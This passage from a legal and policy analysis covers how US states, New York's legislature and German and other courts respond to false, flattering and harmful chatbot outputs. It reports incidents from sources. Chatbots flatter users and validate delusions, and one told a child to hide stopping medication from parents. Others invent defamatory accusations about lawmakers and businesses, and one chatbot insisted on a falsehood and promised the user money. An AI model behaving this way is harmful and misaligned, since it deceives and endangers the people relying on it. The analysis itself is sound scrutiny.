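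Pieces must also give every current and future customer documentation of harmful uses and misuses that it knows about or could reasonably discover. The documentation has to cover

- the type of data and models behind the product
- its intended purpose, with guidance for users
- known limitations, including risks to patients and healthcare providers
- whatever else a user needs to understand the output and monitor it for inaccuracies.

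The company paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. It must answer the state's questions about compliance within 30 days, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024).

Texas did not set a maximum error rate or choose a measure, so it did not have to find one test that suits every product. A hospital that knows how a measure is defined can at least ask whether it fits the hospital's own use. But Pieces has to explain a measure only if it advertises one, so it could avoid this duty by advertising no figures. The duty to document limitations is harder to avoid because it applies whatever the company advertises. Since the two sides settled, no court decided whether the advertised rate was wrong.

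### The federal inquiry into ChatGPT

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar ban on unfair and deceptive practices nationwide. In February 2023 it warned companies not to exaggerate what their AI products could do. It said a claim could be deceptive if it lacked scientific support or was true only under certain conditions, and that a company could not simply blame the developer of the underlying technology if something went wrong.

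That July, news leaked that the FTC was investigating OpenAI. The agency asked about data security, how OpenAI dealt with ChatGPT's false statements about real people, and what complaints it had received about them. This went further than the Texas case because it concerned the chatbot's answers as well as the company's advertising. OpenAI had warned users from the start that ChatGPT could be wrong, which makes it harder to argue that the company deceived them about its reliability. The FTC would have a clearer case if it showed that false statements caused substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid, which is the federal test for an unfair practice. Someone like Arve Hjalmar Holmen, whom ChatGPT falsely described as a murderer, cannot avoid the answers other users receive about him.

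Texas settled with Pieces fourteen months later, when the FTC had still announced no result. But within days of that settlement, the FTC announced several enforcement actions over AI.

### What the attorneys general mean by "delusional"

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and the makers of several companion chatbots, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The signatories, listed in the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025), represented 38 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Neither California nor Texas signed. Fox Rothschild's *40 State AGs Warn Against Delusional LLM Outputs* (2025) incorrectly gives the total as 40 states. An August letter on child safety had 44 signatories, which may have added to the confusion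 (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders*, 2025).

The attorneys general (2025) define a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". "Delusional" describes the chatbot's answer, not the user's state of mind, so a wrong election date would qualify. The definition also includes "anthropomorphic" outputs, in which a chatbot presents itself as a living person. Sycophancy is the single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example by flattering users, validating their doubts or fuelling their anger.

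Most of the incidents in the letter concern suicide, violence, psychosis or the treatment of children, and few resemble an invented fare policy. The closest is a case of bromide poisoning, described in a medical report, in which AI use played a part. The examples cover several problems that need different remedies.

| Problem | Example from the letter | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A chatbot insisted that it was real and was "blushing" | The user believes something untrue |
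| Flattery | A chatbot told a user that questioning it was a sign of sanity | The user becomes surer of a mistaken belief |
| Encouragement of harm | A chatbot told a child to stop taking prescribed medication and hide this from their parents | The user follows the advice, whether or not it contains a false statement |

One chatbot response can involve all of these, but a developer would have to test for them separately. To find factual errors, a tester can compare details such as dates with a reliable record. To detect flattery, she might ask the same question with and without a hint of what the user hopes to hear, and see whether the answer changes. To test for encouragement of self-harm, she would need conversations with simulated users in distress. A model that has learnt to answer "I don't know" would invent fewer dates, but it might still tell a paranoid user that his suspicions were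 reasonable.

The attorneys general trace much of the flattery to reinforcement learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings of a model's answers. Raters often prefer answers that agree with them. The letter cites OpenAI's admission in May 2025 that feedback such as users' thumbs-up ratings could unintentionally make a model more sycophantic. Flattery and confident guessing therefore have a similar origin, since developers reward both without meaning to. This supports treating flattery as a product fault, even when the user enjoys it.

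### Recalls, incident logs and notices to users

The attorneys general listed 16 changes and asked the companies to commit to them by 16 January 2026. Several concern child safety or the companies' internal organisation, such as keeping safety decisions separate from revenue decisions. Others would create a system for finding and correcting bad outputs, with duties before and after release.

Before release, a company would run "reasonable and appropriate" safety tests and publish the results. It would submit its models to independent audits that state and federal regulators could review. It would also let academics and civil society groups test a model before launch, without retaliation, and publish their findings without the company's approval. Access before launch would help with a problem the broadcasters and AlgorithmWatch faced in Europe, where they could test chatbots only after the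 public was using them.

A company that could not stop dangerous outputs would have to recall the product. The attorneys general cite a checklist from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that oversees recalls of goods such as toys and appliances. In an ordinary recall, the maker stops selling the product, tells buyers about the defect and offers a repair, replacement or refund.

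A provider can withdraw a chatbot much faster than a manufacturer can recover a faulty heater, because the model runs on the provider's servers. OpenAI did something similar in April 2025 when it reversed an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT too flattering. But a recall works best when a defect affects one version and a better one is available. Every language model produces some false statements, and an older replacement may produce more. Providers also cannot recall an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, from people who have already downloaded it.

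After release, companies would keep a public log of incidents and corrective measures, with a timeline for responding. The letter suggests 24 hours for high-risk outputs. When a company detected a problem, it would publish the specific changes it made to training data, fine-tuning and tests. It would also track complaints about sycophancy and publish summary statistics. These disclosures would give the public evidence that only providers now have, but they could also make diligent companies look worse, because those that search hardest for errors will have the longest logs. Independent tests would help readers tell a careful provider from an unreliable one.

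The attorneys general also want companies to "promptly, clearly, and directly" notify users who have seen a potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional output. Data breach laws in every US state similarly require companies to tell people when someone has obtained certain personal information about them. In both cases the company may know about the problem while the person at risk does not.

Direct notice to affected users may be the letter's most valuable idea for dealing with errors that users cannot recognise themselves. If a provider discovers that its chatbot has been giving the wrong maximum dose for a common painkiller, it could search its stored conversations for that answer and write to the people who received it. The permanent accuracy notice that the letter also demands cannot tell those people that their answer was wrong.

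A duty to notify users of every error would be unworkable. A data breach is usually a distinct event, whereas chatbots produce false statements all the time and providers don't know about most of them. If only one in a thousand of the 700 million people who use leading AI systems each week received a potentially harmful false answer, companies would have to send 700,000 notices a week, and many users would soon ignore them. To find errors, providers would also have to examine private conversations about health or money, and they may have no way to contact someone who used a chatbot without an account. A narrower duty would avoid much of this by covering only specific errors that the provider has confirmed and that could cause serious injury or loss.

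### From the letter to the lawsuits

The letter's signatories warned that companies without adequate safeguards might be violating existing laws, but the letter created no new legal duties. The signatories asked the companies to reply by email and meet with their offices. Because they did not ask for public replies, outsiders cannot easily find out which companies agreed to which changes.

In June 2026 a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for documents about its activities, and the company promised to "engage constructively", as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general*. Florida sued OpenAI that month, the first state to do so. On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts. Five of these eight states had signed the December letter, as had Florida.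 The letter had support from both parties, but all of the eight states except Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced their delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped some of them plan attacks. Much of the litigation concerns teenagers, and part concerns AI agents that hacked other companies. The claim closest to the Pieces case is that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). A court can assess that claim by comparing the company's public statements with its internal records, without deciding how many wrong answers a chatbot may give.

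OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are better than those of many competitors. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and the incidents in the lawsuits may all have happened before then. The states answer that the current version is not clearly safer. Consumer protection suits have changed other technology products. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram in a settlement covering claims by nearly every state.

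### Objections to state enforcement

Companies complain that consumer protection laws are too vague for them to know what to do. Two lawyers, Bracewell and Syed (2026), argue in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that Texas reads its deception law as covering almost any public statement that differs from what the company does. On that reading, the state can act over an old or subjective statement even if no consumer saw it or relied on it. A provider that once described its chatbot as "reliable" could not easily predict whether it had broken the law.

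This objection has little force against the Pieces case, since the seller chose to make a precise claim of "less than 1 in 100,000." It is much stronger against the December letter, in which the attorneys general wrote that developers "must ensure" their products do not provide sycophantic or delusional outputs. They defined "delusional" to include anything false, so no current model could comply. Their demand for reasonable tests is more realistic. Broad laws can reach new products before a legislature has studied them, but states could clarify their expectations by specifying which errors are serious enough to require a recall or a notice.

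The technology industry also objects to following different rules in 50 states, which it says would weaken American companies against Chinese competitors. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reported that, in the week the letter became public, President Trump was planning an executive order to stop states from regulating AI. The order he signed on 11 December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and a general ban on deceptive advertising is not an AI law in the usual sense.

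Congress could do more, because a federal statute can override state law. In November 2025 Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined 36 others in opposing a proposal that, in his view, would have stopped states from regulating AI and from taking enforcement action over the harm it causes (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Joins Coalition Objecting to Federal Moratorium on State Regulation*, 2025). William Tong of Connecticut argued that states had to act because of an "inexcusable federal vacuum". The case for a single national standard is strongest for technical requirements such as tests and incident logs, because it would be expensive for a provider to repeat them in 50 versions. The case is weak for false advertising, since a company can obey every state's law by making only claims it can support.

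The First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertisements, so free speech is a minor obstacle to cases like the one against Pieces. Rules that govern a chatbot's answers or require warnings are easier to challenge, as the debate over New York's vetoed bill on accuracy notices shows. The attorneys general reply in part that some speech is already criminal. They cite *Commonwealth v. Carter*, in which Massachusetts's highest court upheld the conviction of a young woman who pressed her boyfriend to kill himself. That precedent may help a state act against a chatbot that encourages suicide, but it doesn't support punishing an ordinary factual mistake.

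## New York's vetoed bill on accuracy notices

The attorneys general could only ask companies to put a permanent accuracy notice on their chatbots, but New York's legislature tried to require one. It passed a bill almost unanimously in March 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on 20 November.

### The false allegations against lawmakers

In April 2024 someone sent the Albany news outlet City & State a screenshot of Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook Messenger. The user had typed a state lawmaker's name and the words "sexual harassment", and the chatbot had described an incident that never happened. Reporters tried the same prompt with more than a dozen lawmakers. For most of them the chatbot made up similar stories that included investigations and lost committee posts, according to City & State's *Meta AI falsely claims lawmakers were accused of sexual harassment* (2024).

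Meta AI invented nothing about Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez or Chuck Schumer, who are far better known than most state legislators. This fits the theory of Kalai and colleagues, which predicts more errors about people who rarely appear in the training text. The wording of the prompt also mattered. When reporters asked directly whether a lawmaker had been accused of sexual harassment, the chatbot often answered correctly that it could find no such information.

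Meta's AI chatbot falsely linked lawmakers to harassment, including Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assembly Member Clyde Vanel, who led the legislature's panels on internet technology. The office of the state's attorney general, Letitia James, repeated the test, and the chatbot cited fake articles from the New York Times and CBS News. James wrote to Meta to ask how it checked facts, what it disclosed about accuracy and how users could report errors, according to City & State's *State AG demands answers about Meta AI chatbot's false accusations* (2024).

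Meta apologised and said it already told users that responses might be "inaccurate or inappropriate". On Meta's account, then, the product that led Gonzalez and Vanel to propose an accuracy notice already had one. The notice had not stopped the chatbot from generating the false allegations, and it would have done little to help a lawmaker whose neighbour believed them.

Vanel had a better argument for the bill. His office found that only half of eight common chatbots warned users consistently, according to City & State's *Bill to add AI disclaimers appears ready to pass this session* (2024). He said he wanted developers to build smarter systems but also wanted people to understand "that they're not perfect".

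### How the text changed

Vanel introduced his bill on 3 May 2024, a week after the first news report. The drafts in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A10103B* (2024) show that the bill originally covered only systems designed for consumers and required a warning that outputs "may be inaccurate". Later drafts removed the restriction to consumer products and extended the warning to "inaccurate and/or inappropriate", nearly the same phrase Meta used.

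The legislature did not pass the bill in time that year, and the sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it by 60 votes to 1 that March, according to Byte Back's *Analyzing New York's Generative AI Warnings Bill* (2025), but the Assembly amended it, so the Senate had to vote again. According to PRIA's *Requires notices on generative artificial intelligence systems*, the Assembly passed the bill on 28 January 2026, and the Senate passed it on 9 March by 58 votes to 2.

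The final version of the bill, New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), applies to the "owner, licensee or operator" of a generative AI system. If a bank runs a customer chatbot on a model it licenses from OpenAI, this phrase could cover both companies, and the bill does not specify which must add the notice.

The bill would have required a notice, displayed "clearly and conspicuously" on the system's user interface, warning that outputs may be inaccurate. It left the wording to the company. According to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026), ChatGPT already displayed such a notice, but Grok had a warning only in its terms of service. Grok's operator would have had to display the warning on the interface.

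Legislators made two useful cuts in the final version. They removed "inappropriate", which depends on taste much more than "inaccurate" does. They also removed a requirement that the warning "consistently apprise" users, which might have forced companies to repeat it. But they did not define "clearly and conspicuously". Vanel had said in 2024 that he expected regulations to settle how the notices should look and how often they appear, but the final text does not direct any agency to write those regulations.

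The maximum penalty, by contrast, rose. Under the January 2025 text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2025), a company that failed to warn its users would have owed $25 per user or $100,000, whichever was less, for each calendar year. The final version allowed up to $1,000 per violation and counted each user separately. The table shows the most that a service with 10,000 users could have owed if it notified none of them, counting one violation per user.

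| Version | What the notice must warn of | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, first draft | Inaccurate output | 10,000 × $25 = $250,000, capped | $100,000 a year |
| January 2025 | Inaccurate and/or inappropriate output | 10,000 × $25 = $250,000, capped | $100,000 a year |
| June 2025, final | Inaccurate output | 10,000 × $1,000 | $10 million |

*New York Legislature Passes GenAI Warning Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, describes the change as a reduction from $25,000, but that figure does not appear in the January 2025 text. For a service of this size, the maximum rose a hundredfold.

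The maximum penalty could have been even higher, because the bill made each user a separate violation "for each instance" without defining "instance". If it meant a visit, and each of the 10,000 users visited five times, the maximum would have been $50 million. The words "up to" would have allowed a much smaller penalty, but the bill gave no guidance on how to set one. It also gave companies no grace period to fix a missing notice, so a company whose notice disappeared in a software update could have faced the same maximum as one that refused to display it.

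### The objections and the veto

In August 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, asked Hochul to veto the bill. Its letter repeated most of the one it had sent the Assembly in May 2025. CCIA (2026) still objected to the words "consistently apprise" and "inappropriate", although legislators had deleted both fourteen months earlier.

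CCIA warned that a voice assistant might have to speak a warning before each response, but the argument is weaker now because it relied on the deleted requirement. A smaller problem remained, since the final bill required companies to "display" a notice and a smart speaker may have no screen. New York's law on personalised prices already offers a solution, as it requires a disclosure in the same medium as the price. A voice assistant could give its notice aloud during setup.

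CCIA also argued that people stop noticing a warning they see too often. It cited research on cookie notices and on nurses who become used to equipment alarms. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, made the same argument against New York's social media warning labels. The objection is persuasive against constant pop-ups, but the final bill would have allowed a single line of text under the chat box. Users may come to ignore that line too, although it would barely inconvenience them.

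The stronger objection was that a warning about accuracy makes little sense for fiction and art, such as a painting of a dragon. The bill covered systems that generate text, images, video and audio, whatever people used them for. Campbell reports that Netflix and the Motion Picture Association also lobbied the governor on the bill.

The Business Council's *S934-A (Gonzalez) / A3411-B (Vanel)*, a memo from a New York employers' group, added that the bill covered tools companies use only internally. Legislators could have fixed this by again limiting the bill to consumer products, as the first draft did. The council also suggested an exemption modelled on a Colorado law, which requires companies to tell consumers they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. That exemption would not suit an accuracy notice, because people who know they are using AI may not know that it can be wrong. The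 lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, did not know that ChatGPT could invent cases.

Hochul's reasons were similar to those of the employers and the technology companies. She wrote that she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI", but that this bill took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and might present "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". She was concerned that it applied to artistic and expressive content that nobody intends to be factual.

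Governor Hochul has supported other AI rules. Four days after the veto, she signed a five-year ban on toys powered by AI chatbots (Willard and Campbell, 2026). New York also adopted rules for companion chatbots in its 2025–26 budget, and Gonzalez's office said these drew on an earlier version of her notice bill (New York State Senate, 2025).

The governor could also have asked for a narrower bill. New York governors often sign a bill after legislators promise to amend it the following year, and Hochul did this with at least five of the 40 bills she signed in the same batch, according to *Full list* (Clark, 2026). Vanel replied that he had worked with the industry on language flexible enough for different platforms. He hopes to reach a compromise in 2027, and said that if he and the governor disagreed only about "the how", they could discuss it.

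### Whether the First Amendment allows the notice

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts usually scrutinize laws that compel speech, but they are more lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose facts.

The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, a Supreme Court case from 1985. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that the state could require him to disclose this. Under *Zauderer*, a required disclosure about a seller's own goods or services is generally lawful if

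- it is purely factual and uncontroversial
- it is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception
- it is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

An accuracy notice on a chatbot that answers factual questions has a good chance of passing. Every current language model makes errors, and providers say so. Meta even relied on its own warning when it defended its chatbot. The required notice was also short, and companies could choose the wording. New York could cite harms such as the false allegations against its legislators to show that the problem was real.

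CCIA reads the case law too strictly when it claims that courts have allowed mandatory warnings only where the science is "absolute and incontrovertible", as with cigarettes. *Zauderer* itself concerned legal costs and involved no science. MediaPost's *Tech Group Fights Colorado Law Mandating Social Media Warnings* reports that NetChoice objects to Colorado's social media notices because websites would have to discuss "controversial and developing" research on harm to minors. Accuracy notices are different because nobody seriously disputes that chatbots make mistakes.

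A closer comparison is New York's law on personalised prices, which requires sellers to disclose, in a fixed sentence, that an algorithm set a price using the customer's personal data. A federal district court upheld it, and an appeal was pending when the AI bill passed, according to Troutman Pepper Locke. But the pricing notice gives a specific fact about a specific price, while "may be inaccurate" is a general caution that would also be true of a newspaper or an encyclopedia.

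The case against the bill rests mainly on *NIFLA v. Becerra*, a 2018 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled for pregnancy centres that opposed abortion. California had required licensed centres to post a notice about state services that included abortion. The Court refused to apply the lenient test because the notice did not concern the centres' own services and abortion was controversial. It also rejected a separate notice for unlicensed centres, partly because California had not shown that the harm was more than hypothetical. An artist who exhibits a program that generates surreal films could make a similar argument, because her work is not an advertisement and nobody is likely to mistake it for fact.

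The Court also wrote in *NIFLA* that it was not questioning purely factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, which would have helped New York defend the rule for ordinary chatbots. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) made it harder to strike down a whole law on free speech grounds, because a challenger must show that its unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. A court might therefore have protected the artist and left the rule in force for ChatGPT.

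Hochul's constitutional concern was reasonable, but it is a better argument for narrowing the bill than for rejecting accuracy notices. A version limited to consumer products that people use to get factual information would probably survive. (Whether a notice protects a provider from liability for a false answer is a separate matter, which arose in the Munich case over Google's AI Overviews.)

### Whether notices change what people believe

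A lawful notice can still achieve little. In 2024 New York City's official chatbot for businesses carried a disclaimer that it might "occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased" information. Fortune (2024) reported that the chatbot's answers still included the false claim that an employer could legally fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment.

Jessica Bo, Sophia Wan and Ashton Anderson tested a disclaimer against two other remedies in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), a randomised online experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admission test or estimated quantities in images, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some saw the advice with a disclaimer, while others saw it with the uncertain parts highlighted or without the answer stated outright. The remedies reduced reliance on wrong advice but generally did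 not help people rely on the model more appropriately, which also requires accepting correct advice.

For example, suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 90 right and 10 wrong, and a general notice leads a user to reject 20 at random. On average, she avoids two errors and loses 18 correct answers. If the chatbot instead flags 12 answers as doubtful, and eight of those are wrong, she can reject those 12 and avoid eight errors while losing only four correct answers. If she checks the flagged answers instead of rejecting them, she loses only the time it takes to check those 12.

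Some evidence suggests that warnings work better inside an answer. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions and gave some of them answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with the system less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant. A legislature that prescribed the wording of a warning could easily choose the less effective one.

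Mark Steyvers and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025). People overestimated how accurate a model's answers were when they read its usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. When the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to reflect the model's confidence, people judged the answers more accurately. This approach depends on the model having a useful measure of its confidence.

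These experiments measured what people did in a single sitting, with tasks the researchers chose. They cannot settle the dispute over alert fatigue, because someone who notices a warning on the first day may ignore it after a month. They suggest that New York's notice would have been a weak remedy on its own. It might still have been worth having for new users, since adding one line of text would cost a company little.

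### Labels that describe the product

Singapore has proposed giving users more information than a general warning. In July 2024 its digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced plans for safety guidelines under which companies would explain what data a generative AI model or app uses, how it performed in tests and what risks remain. She compared this information to the label on a box of medicine. In May 2025 the government published a draft guide to testing apps built on language models, which covered hallucination as well as data leaks and harmful content. The guide is aimed at developers, so it is a step towards giving users this information but does not itself provide it.

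Singapore already uses labels for another technology. Since 2020 its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme has rated smart devices such as cameras and door locks on four levels, and Wi-Fi routers must meet at least the lowest. A shopper can compare two cameras without understanding how either was tested.

Accuracy is harder to rate this way than whether a router has a unique default password, because a chatbot may be reliable on tax deadlines and poor on rare diseases. The label would have to name the test and the measure, and its date and results would need updating whenever the provider changed the model.

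This kind of label would be most useful to a hospital or school choosing a product, because the buyer has time to compare. Someone who asks a chatbot about a painkiller late at night will probably not open a page of test results first. A chatbot that admits doubt about the dose, or declines to give one, would help that person more than either the label or New York's notice.

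## The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A provider whose accuracy notice tells users to check answers may argue that it is not to blame if they don't. Google made a version of this argument to a Munich court in April 2026, in a case about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its ordinary search results. The court rejected the argument on 28 May, holding that the summaries were Google's own, and ordered the company to stop repeating false statements about two publishers. Courts in the US state of Georgia and in Hangzhou, China, had earlier ruled for chatbot providers, partly because the companies had warned their users.

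### The false link to a scam

The claimants were a Munich publishing house and one of its subsidiaries. The publisher has twelve brands and sells its books and magazines through the online shop Verlagshaus24. When someone typed the shop's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". On 20 January 2026, a search with that word added produced a summary that began with "Yes" and described the business as known for dubious practices. The summary listed subscription traps, demands for money that customers had already paid and frequent changes of name, and advised readers on what to do. Another search six days later produced a similar text.

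Munich Regional Court I (2026) found that the summaries applied information about other companies to the publishers. Both summaries cited a law firm's warning about one of those companies, but the warning did not mention the publishers. None of the other linked pages connected the publishers to those companies either, and the German publishers' and booksellers' association stated in an affidavit that there was no connection.

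Unlike the invented birthdays that Kalai and colleagues describe, this error started from real documents. The model took the accusation from web search results and applied it to the wrong company.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address, so the lawyers resubmitted the complaint through its online form. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. The summaries eventually changed, and later versions warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. But the court found that Google had not checked the disputed summaries against their sources, even after the complaints.

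### Why the summary was Google's own statement

The publishers could not use the GDPR, which protects only people, and the AI Act would only have let them complain to a regulator. They relied instead on the German Civil Code, under which a company can demand that others stop making false statements that damage its reputation. The judges note in the official German text, LG München I (2026), that such a claim does not require fault, so it was enough that Google had caused the damage, even if it had not been careless.

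Google replied that it had only displayed other people's information and had not made any statement itself. German courts generally require an ordinary search engine to act only after someone reports an obvious violation, but anyone who makes a false statement is directly responsible for it. The court therefore had to decide who had made the statement.

The judges noted that the summaries reworded the search results, put them under new headings, and began by confirming the user's suspicion. Above all, the summaries contained accusations that did not appear in any of the linked pages. The judges held Google responsible for the result because it had introduced the AI and it alone could influence the algorithms.

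New wording is a less convincing reason than new accusations for treating an overview as Google's own statement. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two rulings, questions whether rewriting information in natural language should be enough to make it the provider's own. An accurate paraphrase of a newspaper article also uses new words. But the Munich court did not limit Google's responsibility to invented claims. Google pointed to customer reviews that complained of poor service and unfulfilled subscriptions. The judges held that Google had adopted such claims by rewording them. It therefore had to prove that the damaging ones were true, and the reviews did not prove this.

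### Why the protection for search results did not apply

Google relied on two rulings by the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. In 2018 the court ruled that a search engine does not have to check pages before listing them. It reasoned that the operator has no contact with the pages' authors and cannot investigate their claims, and that people could not use the internet without search engines.

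The Munich judges thought neither reason applied to AI Overviews. Google can compare a summary with the pages it draws on without contacting anyone. People can also find what they need from the links alone, so the summary is useful but not essential.

The other ruling, from 2013, concerned autocomplete, the function that suggests search terms. It made Google responsible for a harmful suggestion only once the company knew about it. The Munich court distinguished autocomplete's suggested questions from AI Overviews, which give answers.

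The judges also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy. The publishers could not sue the law firm, because it had never written about them. If Google had to act only on obvious violations, nobody would have to correct a false statement that took some work to disprove.

The court did not clearly decide whether Google must prevent such errors before anyone complains. It said a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but that this made no difference here because the publishers had complained. Whether the duty arises earlier is probably the most important open question in the judgment for providers, since checking every summary is far more work than checking a few thousand complaints. The court also refused to limit the duty to obvious violations.

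### Why telling users to verify was no defence

At the hearing, Google argued that users know they should not blindly trust AI and can follow the links. The court accepted that this might be true but held that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if the audience could disprove it.

The ruling drew on press law. German courts recognise that many people read only the front page of a newspaper, so a publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it. An AI Overview can likewise be understood on its own. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to check every link.

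They also noted that nothing in the summaries indicated that they might be unreliable. Google now ends its AI Overviews with a note in small grey text that AI responses may include mistakes. According to *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries*, an analysis by the German law firm TCI Rechtsanwälte, the judgment does not make clear whether this note was there in January. The court therefore did not decide how much a prominent warning would count. TCI doubts that the current note is enough and suggests putting a warning at the start of the summary.

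Even a prominent warning that AI can be wrong would do little to protect the publishers, because a customer who reads that a shop is a scam may still buy the book elsewhere.

### The injunction and the appeal

The court prohibited Google from repeating eight statements about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary in the form they took in the summaries. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000, or detention of Google's managers for up to six months. The order extends beyond Germany because other EU countries recognise such judgments. It awards the publishers no compensation.

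The summaries had already changed, but this did not help Google. The AI writes a new text for each search, so the accusations could return, and Google had not signed an undertaking to pay a penalty if they did.

The publishers lost on two points. They had not shown that the claim that they worked with a debt collection agency was false, and the court did not think it damaging enough to require Google to prove it true. They also objected to an accusation that they sold subscriptions unethically, but neither summary contained it.

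The ruling is preliminary. Google told Reuters on 12 June that it would appeal, and said the case was about "specific and narrow errors" (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). By early December there were no reports of a decision by the higher court in Munich. German law does not allow a further appeal to the Federal Court of Justice in preliminary cases, so the Munich case could reach that court only after full proceedings. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno expects the Federal Court of Justice to consider the issue sooner in an unfair competition case from Hamm.

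### How other German courts have ruled

A court in Aachen followed the Munich court's reasoning on 24 September, in a case about AI Mode, the part of Google Search where AI writes longer answers. The claimant was a doctor who had recently left a professorship at a university hospital. When a colleague searched for his name with the German word for suspension from duties, AI Mode described a suspension, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes, all of which concerned another former professor.

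The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google replied that it would take no action, and it did not change its position after a lawyer's letter. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) quotes the judges as saying that Google could have put the doctor's objections to its own AI and would have learnt that the statements were false. The doctor got his order less than four weeks after his colleague's discovery, far sooner than anyone has obtained a ruling on a GDPR complaint about ChatGPT's false statements.

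A Berlin court took a different view four days after the Munich ruling. The case, LG Berlin II (2026), began with a request for "scent twins", perfumes that smell like better-known ones. The court rejected claims based on trademark and unfair competition law. According to Grünecker, it held that users take AI summaries to be drawn from other websites, and that Google only provides the technical framework.

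The Berlin court considered whether an AI summary was Google's own advertising, and the Munich court whether Google had to stop a false accusation. A court could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second, so the rulings conflict less than they appear to. But the judges disagreed about what an ordinary user thinks an AI summary is, and a higher court will have to settle that.

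### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. ChatGPT generated text accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money from the group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. The ABA Journal reported that Judge Tracie Cason in Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled against him on 19 May 2025.

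The judge in *Walters v OpenAI* gave three grounds for rejecting the claim, each sufficient on its own, according to Tedone (2026), in *One year on what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*.

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen repeated warnings about mistakes and knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up. Riehl did not in fact believe it.
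- **Fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that the company knew the statement was false or likely to be false.
- **Harm.** Walters admitted that the answer had not damaged him.

*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's point that Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. This is hard to prove while the industry has no agreed standard of care. Guidance such as NIST's might eventually provide one.

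Warnings, along with Riehl's own scepticism, helped OpenAI on the question of what the text meant. They probably did not decide the case, because Walters's admission that he had suffered no harm was enough to defeat it. If a new user had believed the story and a sponsor had then dropped Walters, the court would have faced a much harder case. The Munich judges asked how an ordinary reader would understand the text, and did not need to find a particular reader who believed it.

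### The Hangzhou ruling and China's accuracy duty

*AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay* (Li, 2026) describes a man in China who, in June 2025, asked a chatbot about a university for his sibling's college application. The chatbot gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court, which he did.

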